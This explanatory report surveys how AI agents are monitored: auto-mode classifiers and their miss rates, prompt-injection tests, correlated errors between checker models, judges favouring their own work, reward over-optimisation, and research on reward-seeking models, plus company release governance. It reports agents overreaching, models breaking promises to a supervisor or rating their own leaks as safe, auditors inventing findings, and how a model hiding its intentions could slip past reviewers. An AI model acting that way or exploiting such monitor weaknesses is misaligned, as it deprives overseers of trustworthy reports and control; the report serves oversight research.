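Anthropic removes the agent's messages from the input to auto mode's classifier. An agent about to delete files might write that the user had implicitly approved the deletion, and a classifier that read the message might accept this claim. Without the message, the classifier has to compare the command with what the user wrote. Similarly, a credit clerk might do better to read the order and the bank records without hearing the salesman explain why this builder is different.

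The classifier doesn't receive the results of the agent's commands either, because those results may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of overreaching actions. The agent's arguments may have misled it, or the longer record may have been harder to read. When Anthropic withheld the user's messages too, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

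Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates can only hide evidence, whereas a language model can very easily invent a justification. This difference explains the apparent conflict with the earlier case for hiring opposed advocates.

Hiding information has drawbacks too. If an agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, auto mode's classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. The Codex reviewer can check because it receives the results of commands, but this also exposes it to any text planted in those results. Anthropic's conversation classifiers could not interpret a reply without the request that preceded it, so they improved when they received more text, even though an attacker may have written the request.

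### How often the checkers are wrong

The published error rates come from different tests, so they do not rank the systems.

| Checker | Dangerous cases it missed | Harmless cases it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's User Alignment Critic | Not published at launch | Not published at launch |
| Claude Code's auto mode, early 2026 | 17% of 52 real overreaching actions; 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
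| Codex's auto-review | 9.7% of artificial overreaching actions; 0.7% of artificial prompt injections | 0.9% of real requests that users had approved |
| Claude's conversation classifiers, first version | 4.4% of artificial attacks | 0.38% of real traffic |
| Claude's conversation classifiers, 2026 version | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of real traffic |

The 17% for auto mode is the most informative miss rate because it comes from actions an agent really attempted, but with 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The classifier's hardest task is deciding whether someone has waived a limit. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's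 history.

When dangerous actions are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 10,000 actions reach auto mode's classifier and ten are dangerous. At the published rates, it would block about eight of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. The quick first stage alone would block about nine dangerous actions, but also roughly 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage therefore misses about one more dangerous action but avoids some 800 interruptions, which is a good trade for routine programming but perhaps not for a hospital's patient records.

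The improvement in Claude's conversation classifiers is also less certain than it looks. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design in 695,000 attempts, and one in the newer design in 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found about four, so the difference could be luck. The fall in false alarms is much better established because it was measured on a large amount of ordinary traffic.

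Developers can also choose to accept more false alarms. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic said it did this because misuse could be catastrophic, and it knew the blocks would frustrate legitimate biologists. Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 did at launch, but Anthropic expected it to keep blocking some harmless uses. Anthropic decides how much caution to apply, even though the false alarms fall on biologists with harmless questions.

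### Compared with a person clicking "approve"

An automatic checker that misses 17% of dangerous actions would be a poor substitute for a careful expert, but it may still be better than a tired user. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, so many of them probably have formal authority over the agent but little real authority.

Anthropic compared human review with auto mode in a test with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests.

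Testers with nothing at stake may pay less attention than programmers working on their own projects. But the experiment suggests that adding a hurried human to the automatic check would help little. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89% for auto mode alone.

Anthropic also brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test auto mode. Apollo planted artificial attacks in records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never had access to, auto mode now caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

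Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to make 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's auto-review. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. The test provides little evidence about how well auto mode's classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models without it. Auto-review made a larger difference, cutting the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

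Most of these tests involve honest mistakes, overreach or attacks by outsiders. *AI control* means safety measures that assume a model may work against its overseers. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because the model's requests may look harmless and the reviewer never sees what the model does inside the sandbox. A low miss rate on ordinary mistakes is therefore weak evidence that a checker would catch such a model.

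### Planning, judging and acting in separate systems

The checkers described so far monitor an agent that makes and carries out its own plans. Eric Drexler's 2023 *open agency model* divides that agent's work among separate systems and people. Some AI systems propose alternative plans, others judge them, people choose among them, and further systems carry out limited tasks. For example, a famine charity might have several models propose delivery routes and others estimate how much food each route would deliver and how many hours the drivers would work. The director would choose a route, and another system would book the trucks.

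This arrangement lets people compare plans before any is carried out, and no single system needs both a broad goal and the power to pursue it. But the director relies on the estimates, so an exhausted driver could still end up on the road if all the judging models make the same mistake. Dividing the work also takes time, which matters if a bridge closes while the trucks are moving. Drexler's proposal rests on argument rather than experiments.

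*Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) applies a similar division to security. It separates the process that reasons from the one that acts and puts a validator between them, a design that borrows from OpenSSH's split into two processes. Fixed rules settle most requests, and a language model judges only some of the harder ones. The reasoning process cannot change the validator, whose settings are compiled into its code.

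Fokou tested the validator by sending it harmful commands directly, as if an attacker already controlled the agent. The validator blocked 277 of 280 attacks (98.9%), with no false alarms. This supports the claim that it can block harmful commands even when the agent's own judgement has failed. The test is weaker evidence about everyday work, where it is often hard to tell what the user wanted. The fixed rules could meet all three of Anderson's requirements, but the language model that handles harder cases cannot meet the third.

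Other designs are modeled on the branches of government. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) calls the agent that proposes an action legislative, the critic that can veto it judicial, and the software that carries it out executive. The comparison is loose, because an agent that proposes a change to a shop's schedule is more like a sales team submitting an order than a legislature making a law.

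As a useful safeguard, Pan and Hou's system passes every action through software that checks the user's permissions and which shops the action affects, even when the task is too minor for a critic. On the business platform where they deployed it, 55% of tasks skipped the critic. They report that 88.9% of tasks succeeded and that errors from unreviewed risky actions occurred at a rate of 0.5%. This was about as safe as giving every task the full review and cost 58.2% less. These results show that the arrangement can work on the designers' own platform, but other businesses may have risks that are harder to sort.

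*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) addresses a weakness of checking actions one at a time. An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and to send an email, but should not send an email after reading the file. Tallam's design keeps track of earlier actions and lets an agent pass on only part of its authority to another agent. In tests, the central decision software applied these restrictions correctly within millionths of a second. Tallam has not yet tested the whole design with a working agent. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) also proposes a three-way separation of powers for AI agents in large companies, but reports no experimental results.

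*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) is the most literal version of a constitution for AI agents. It deals with agents that belong to different people and trade with one another, so no single company can set the rules for all of them. Under the proposal, agents write rules for their joint work as *smart contracts*, which are programs on a blockchain, a shared public record. Ordinary software carries out the work under these contracts, and people judge disputes. Each agent's human owner receives its rewards and penalties.

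*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), an earlier working paper, illustrates the idea with an imagined system for settling payments across borders. Ruan and Zhang go further and plan an experiment in which 50 to 1,000 agents share a limited resource. They fixed its design in advance, which makes it harder to choose a measure afterwards that makes the results look better.

AgentCity partly reverses the separation between pursuing an objective and setting its limits, because the agents that compete for work also help write the budgets, deadlines and quality standards for it. Ruan and Zhang cite the political economist Elinor Ostrom's finding that people comply more with rules they have made themselves than with identical rules imposed from outside. AI agents may not behave the same way. They could also agree on a low quality standard that suits them all, as firms in a cartel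 agree on a high price. To guard against this, the design lets only people change the basic rules, including how the system rates agents' reputations and when it freezes their work.

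## When does an AI checker stop being independent?

Most of these designs rely on one model to catch another's mistakes. A developer can easily add a second model by running another copy, but two models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

### Missing the same cases

Suppose a coding agent overlooks 10% of the violations in its own plans, and the model that checks it also misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of violations get past both. *Shared errors*, which are mistakes that both models make on the same cases, raise that figure. If each model misses a share *p* of violations, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), the share that gets past both is

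*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.1 and *ρ* = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. The checker misses 55% of the violations that the agent overlooks, although a test of the checker alone would show a miss rate of 10%. A cruder checker that missed 40% of violations, but independently of the agent, would be better, because only 4% would get past both.

If both models improved until each missed only 1% of violations, and the correlation between their misses stayed at 0.5, far fewer violations would get through, but the checker would still stop only about half of those the agent overlooked.

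*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often models give the same wrong answer, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and the other with 71. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

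Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably agree more often than chance too. These figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not estimates of *ρ*.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that is closer to it:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

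The agent and checker in the example are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. At *ρ* = 0.5 they agree on 91%, and the measure is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

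Goel's team had nine models judge, without an answer key, the answers 39 models gave on a hard general-knowledge test. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. One Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. The average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84. Part of that correlation arises because accurate models resemble one another, but after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained.

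They also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that continues, AI checkers will become less independent as people rely on them more.

### A checker from another company

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that taking the checker from a different model family helps, but not very much. On the larger leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies, and a shared architecture added another 7.6 points. On the smaller leaderboard, a shared company added only 2.2 points, less than half the effect of a moderate increase in one model's accuracy.

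Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A developer who wants an independent checker would do better to measure how often the two models make the same errors on the task than to assume that a competitor's model will differ.

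Adding more checkers may not solve the problem either. Kim's team simulated 20 employers, each of which used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with the roughly 0.3% expected if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of that agreement is legitimate, since some applicants fit a job better than others, but the employers' rankings were clearly not independent.

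Different models do seem able to learn from each other. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, and the larger models improved most on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. They note that all of this evidence is correlational, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it less capable. The evidence also comes from models released by early 2025 and mostly from multiple-choice questions, so today's models could share more or fewer mistakes on a task such as reviewing an agent's commands.

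### Going easy on its own work

A checker may also favour work because it produced that work. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that language models could recognise their own writing and tended to prefer it, which researchers call *self-preference*. But a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that counting how often a model picks its own answers cannot separate the two explanations.

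A model often misjudges the questions it answers badly, so even counting only the cases where it wrongly votes for itself may not isolate favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares such votes with a control group over 37,448 pairs of answers. Only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the level in the control group. Some bias remained in translation, following instructions and questions about language understanding. Much of what looked like favouritism was therefore probably poor judgement, which a different judge would fix only if it were also a better one.

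*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) keeps the action the same and changes only how the model encounters it. In one condition, the model takes an action and then rates it in the same conversation. In the other, it rates the same action in a new conversation, where the action appears as material from a user. All ten models tested were more lenient towards their own actions in at least some settings.

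In one test, models wrote fixes for software bugs and rated whether the fixes were correct. When they did the rating in a new conversation, they rated a working fix above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when they rated a fix in the reply after they wrote it, and to 89% when they rated it in the same reply. Ratings rose more for faulty fixes, where leniency does the most harm, than for working ones. In another test, models were five times more likely to approve code that had followed a planted malicious instruction. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked them.

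The bias was strongest when a model had just taken the action itself, and weak or absent when the researchers inserted somebody else's action into the conversation. Telling a model that it had written something was not enough to produce the bias, and giving models more room to reason did not reliably reduce it. Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples from other sources, so a monitor could pass that test and then do much worse when judging its own work.

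A developer can easily remedy this by having the same model judge each action in a new conversation, the condition that produced the 99% figure. The evidence for this remedy is good. Codex's reviewer and Claude Code's classifier already run separately from the agents they check. By this standard, asking an agent at the end of a task whether it did anything risky is a poor check.

It may also be wise to leave out any label that names the author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels can bias judges in either direction, which is somewhat at odds with the weak effect that Khullar and colleagues found. Attempts to train the preference away are at an earlier stage. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores changing the style of the answers and the judge's training data, but calls this an initial attempt.

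### Past the peak

When a developer uses a checker's scores to train an agent, the agent's behaviour shifts towards whatever the checker scores highly, including behaviour it scores highly by mistake. Researchers call this *over-optimisation* when the agent's scores rise but its real performance gets worse.

Gao and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they let one reward model, the "gold standard", stand in for people. They trained other reward models to imitate it, trained language models to score well on the imitations, and then looked at what the gold standard made of the results. For reinforcement learning, the gold-standard score followed

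*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original model's. The constant *α* reflects how much training helps at first and *β* how quickly the benefit fades. Both depend on things like the size of the imitation and how much data it learned from.

With *α* = 3 and *β* = 1, for example, the true score rises to about 7.4 at *d* = 7.4, falls to 4.4 at *d* = 15 and returns to zero at about *d* = 20. Whatever the constants, the gain is gone once *d* reaches about 2.72 times its value at the peak. A developer who looks only at the imitation's score won't notice, because that score can keep improving throughout.

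The general shape seems more reliable than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, but a quadratic curve fits those results about as well as the formula does. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao's team did not find an explicit rule for how more preference data changes the curve, so it would be hard to calculate in advance when to stop.

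*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains the turning point geometrically. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. Suppose a model can divide up to 10 points of effort between accuracy (*a*) and polish (*b*). The checker scores an answer at *a* + 2*b*, while its real value to the user is 2*a* + *b*. The possible mixes form a triangle, and each formula rises fastest in one direction across it. The two directions are only 37 degrees apart, so the checker looks like a decent guide.

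Training starts from zero and moves in the direction that raises the checker's score fastest, adding two points of polish for each point of accuracy. This also helps the user. When the effort runs out, at *a* = 3.3 and *b* = 6.7, the checker's score is 16.7 and the real value is 13.3. From there training can only move along the edge of the triangle, trading accuracy for polish. Each point traded raises the checker's score by 1 and lowers the real value by 1. Once all the effort goes into polish, the score is 20 and the real value is 10. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor similarly puts every hour into speed once speed earns a bonus.

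One remedy is to stop training before the real value starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a stopping rule that provably avoids this decline, but the rule requires a bound on how far the checker's scores can be from the truth. Without that bound, the developer needs a second, more trustworthy measurement to see when the decline starts.

### Working for the grader

A model might also learn a more general habit from training, which is to work out what its grader rewards and do it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their definition of a grader includes both the program that scores a model in training and a monitor that watches it in use.

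Reward-seeking is different from reward-hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), by one of the study's co-authors, gives an example of each without the other. A simulated boat earned a high reward by spinning around instead of racing, but it had no concept of reward to seek. A model might see a way to rig some software tests but decide against it only because it expects the grader to notice. That model behaves as intended, so a checker that looks only at behaviour would find nothing wrong.

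To find out whose preferences a model followed, Højmark's team gave two copies of it opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which OpenAI's grader rewarded one thing and OpenAI's leaders wanted another. The documents for the second copy swapped the two preferences. If the copies then behaved differently, the difference showed whether the model followed the grader or the leaders. Changing beliefs about the grader alone had not worked, because models tended to infer that everyone else wanted what the grader wanted.

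The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four coding tests. They then applied it to four snapshots from a reinforcement learning run, without safety training, for OpenAI's o3 model. Later snapshots sided more with the grader on trivial matters such as the choice of quotation marks in code. Their choices between users, OpenAI's leaders and European law changed comparatively little, so the later snapshots had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

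Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was the more honest of the two when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and a developer who saw only those results might think training had improved it. A test in which the model could falsify reports produced similar results. The researchers also examined models that others had trained to cheat on software tests. On one coding-style choice, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in the Chinese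 model Kimi K2.5.

These results don't show that released models behave this way. The beliefs were artificial, the snapshots had no safety training, and the increase over the o3 run was small or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models had different training, so both results may be right.

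*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to predict when reward-seeking will spread. The equation relates a trait's growth to its correlation with reproductive success, which the paper replaces with reward. Suppose 20% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader and receive an average reward of 0.8, while the rest average 0.5. If a round of training reweights answers in proportion to their reward, the share with such reasoning rises to 0.16/0.56, or about 29%. In tests on small language models, the equation tracked the spread of artificial traits very closely. A trait that no answer displayed could not spread, however much reward it would have earned.

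Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) gives a more general framework. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments. Working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in every environment, whereas a trick for one kind of coding test earns reward only on that kind of test. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model.

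If that is right, a standard remedy may backfire. Developers often correct a bad habit by training on a wider range of situations, so that the habit is no longer rewarded. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly anticipates its grader earns full marks in the new situations too, so training does not push the model to change.

### Checks kept out of training

Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative. Developers can therefore reserve some checks for deciding whether a model is acceptable and never use them to train it.

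Suppose a company produces 100 candidate models, ten of which are dangerous, and a check catches eight of those ten with no false alarms. If the company discards the eight, two of the remaining 92 are dangerous, or about 2%. If it instead trains the eight until they pass, and this changes their test results but not their behaviour elsewhere, all 100 pass and 10% are dangerous. Retraining will usually do some good, so the actual share should be between 2% and 10%, but the company can't find out where in that range it falls by running the same check again.

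Gao's experiment supports withholding a check from training, since only the gold standard, which was not used directly to train the language models, revealed the decline. The case of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also supports this, since the model still misbehaved in other situations after it had learned to pass the blackmail test. Both cases show that a withheld check can reveal a problem, but not that it will. A reward-seeking model might do well on a check it has never seen if it can guess what the check rewards.

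The checker needs the same protection, because developers train it too. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When each investigation earned a single score, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions they had not established. Rewarding the stronger of two investigations of the same model worked better. The auditors also raised too many false alarms unless they practised on models without hidden bad behaviour, which made up half of the best training mix. Trained this way, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.7 for audit quality on cases outside its training, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6.

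### What spot checks can find

People can also re-check a sample of the checker's decisions. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. They recommend a similar check, which is to measure each judge's error on each model against answers known to be correct.

Spot checks measure common errors well. In Gujarat, false readings were so common that re-measuring a sample could easily expose a dishonest auditor. Rare errors are much harder to find. If an agent and its checker have let ten dangerous actions through among 10,000 approvals, a person who examines 200 of them at random has only an 18% chance of seeing even one. For a 95% chance, the person would have to examine about 2,600. They would also have to recognise the dangerous action, which Anthropic's paid testers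 usually failed to do.

A company could save effort by having two models check every action and sending people only the cases where the models disagree. This would help with ordinary mistakes, but it would never reveal an error that both models make, because they agree on those cases. The sample that people review therefore has to include some actions that both models approved, even though nearly all of them will be harmless.

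## Who can stop a release inside an AI company?

When a check finds a fault in a new model, the company that built it still has to decide whether to release it. Waiting costs sales, and a rival may release first. The executives who make that decision are pursuing an objective too, so OpenAI and Anthropic have each set up a body meant to restrain them.

OpenAI's governance structure was the first to face a serious test. In 2023 a non-profit controlled the company, and the non-profit's board could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that people still dispute what happened, but that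 an independent review found the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety.

So we can learn little from the episode about how OpenAI would have handled a dangerous model, but more about the power to dismiss. The board had the formal authority to remove Altman but lacked the real authority to keep him out, because it could not make the staff stay or the investors keep funding the company.

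Dismissal is also a clumsy way to enforce a limit. A director who thinks one model needs another month of testing probably doesn't want to replace the chief executive over it. Montesquieu's executive could block a law without getting rid of the legislature, and a board that wants to restrain a company needs a similar power to block a release without firing the chief executive.

### OpenAI's safety committee

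OpenAI acquired such a power in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and holds 26% of the shares. OpenAI made a series of commitments in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) in return for the Attorney General's promise not to object to the change.

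Under the memorandum, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and sees the information its directors see. Only the foundation's board can appoint those directors, and it can also remove them. On safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

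The memorandum also makes these powers harder to remove. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority, and must give 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to give up its exclusive right to appoint directors. If OpenAI and the attorney general disagree about the terms, a court in San Francisco decides. Saltzer and Schroeder ask who can change the list, and who can change who may change it. At OpenAI, that chain therefore ends outside the company.

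The main doubt is whether the committee is independent enough to use its power. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who was not also a director of the company, so the committee's other members oversaw a business they helped to run. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, argued that this overlap significantly undermines the foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors. Most of the foundation's directors would have to dismiss themselves or their colleagues to use that power.

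OpenAI had promised to have a second foundation-only director within a year, and Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) includes the same term. OpenAI appointed one in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. The memorandum's remedy for directors who serve on both boards is annual training in their separate duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers.

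The rule that directors consider only the mission is less strict than it sounds. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who sincerely believes humanity is better off if OpenAI builds that intelligence first can approve a risky release without thinking about money. The director of the famine charity had the same difficulty with her drivers' hours.

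The committee may also lack the means to find out what it needs to know. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The foundation could fix this because the memorandum obliges the company to provide it with staff and access to research free of charge. If the two can't agree on how much is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.

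### The ordinary decision at OpenAI

Most releases don't depend on the committee's veto. OpenAI sets out its limits on catastrophic risk in its *Preparedness Framework*, which has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for how dangerous a model's abilities are. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them, and the committee oversees that decision. According to Stokel-Walker, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

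So Altman decides unless the committee steps in. Kolter testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that there had been no pushback. This testimony comes closer than any other public evidence about either company to showing that someone other than the chief executive can slow down a release. But Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside the company knows why the committee intervened. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that the delays did them little harm.

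The company also writes and revises the framework. It is unclear whether the committee must approve changes, because its approval right covers actions "relating to safety and security" and OpenAI has not published the contract that defines those words. By September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the framework for 17 months, although it had promised to review it at least once a year. The framework still described the company before its restructuring and did not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

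In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Not For Private Gain objects that the new document omits several of the older one's promises, including the promise to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical threshold. California can penalise OpenAI for violating the new document, but the promise to stop development, which would cost the company most, is in the older one, which is harder to enforce.

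### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Instead of a foundation, it has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, with seats for five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. The trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

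The trust's power comes from a single share that carries no right to profits. The company's seven founders jointly hold another such share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all other shareholder decisions, including the election of the other three directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes these arrangements from the company's prospectus, and its share counts imply that the founders own roughly a tenth of the company. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share follows the public's votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

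This protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster releases, since they can't vote out the directors. It doesn't protect against founders who want the same thing, so Anthropic relies on the trust for that.

The trust has the right to appoint a majority of the board, but it can lose that majority when one of its seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October, before the listing, the trust had filled only three of its four seats. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected a third director. If the trust's three appointees had voted one way and the other three directors the other way, the chief executive would have broken the tie. The trust could have prevented this by filling its fourth seat.

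Trustees elect their own successors, but Anthropic's founders helped choose the first ones. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell what it would take to change or dissolve the trust.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff write a report on the risks of the company's models, and a separate group of staff looks for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a release. They inform the board and the trust of their decision afterward.

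That officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves releases and receives reports of violations. The Columbia investigators would have wanted to keep these jobs away from the people running the programme. An independent person with these jobs would be in a strong position, but the officer is an employee who shares the final decision with the chief executive. As protections, staff can report a violation to another executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and at least one board member receives any report about the officer's conduct.

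Changes to the policy need the board's approval, and the board must consult the trust first. In an April 2026 update, Anthropic (2026) also gave the trust the right to receive regular briefings, request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewer. These additions are sensible because a trustee who hears about a model only after its approval has little real authority over it.

It is still uncertain who would win a dispute over a release. Frazier had not found anything in the prospectus that explicitly requires executives to defer to the board. Boards can normally give orders to a chief executive, so Anthropic's could presumably stop a release if it learned of the problem in time. The trust would have to work through the board by persuading or replacing its appointees, and those directors might then have to threaten to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board had a similar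 power in 2023. OpenAI's committee now has a more direct power, though its members are less separate from the company than Anthropic's trustees are.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and has no comparable foundation or trust. Within months of Anthropic's first safety framework, it adopted a broadly similar one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they often include conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight. METR describes these as commitments and intentions, and a company that writes its own policy can usually rewrite it, as Anthropic did.

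### The promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the company would pause training, regardless of what competitors were doing. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

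In February 2026 Anthropic dropped it, explaining that the thresholds had turned out to be hard to apply (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't use those tests to show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might not be able to achieve some safeguards for later levels alone. For example, the highest standard of security against theft in a report by the research institute RAND is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from intelligence agencies.

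Anthropic could have kept the promise but defined the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet. It rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. That counts in Anthropic's favour, since loosening a limit by redefining it is harder to notice than openly removing it.

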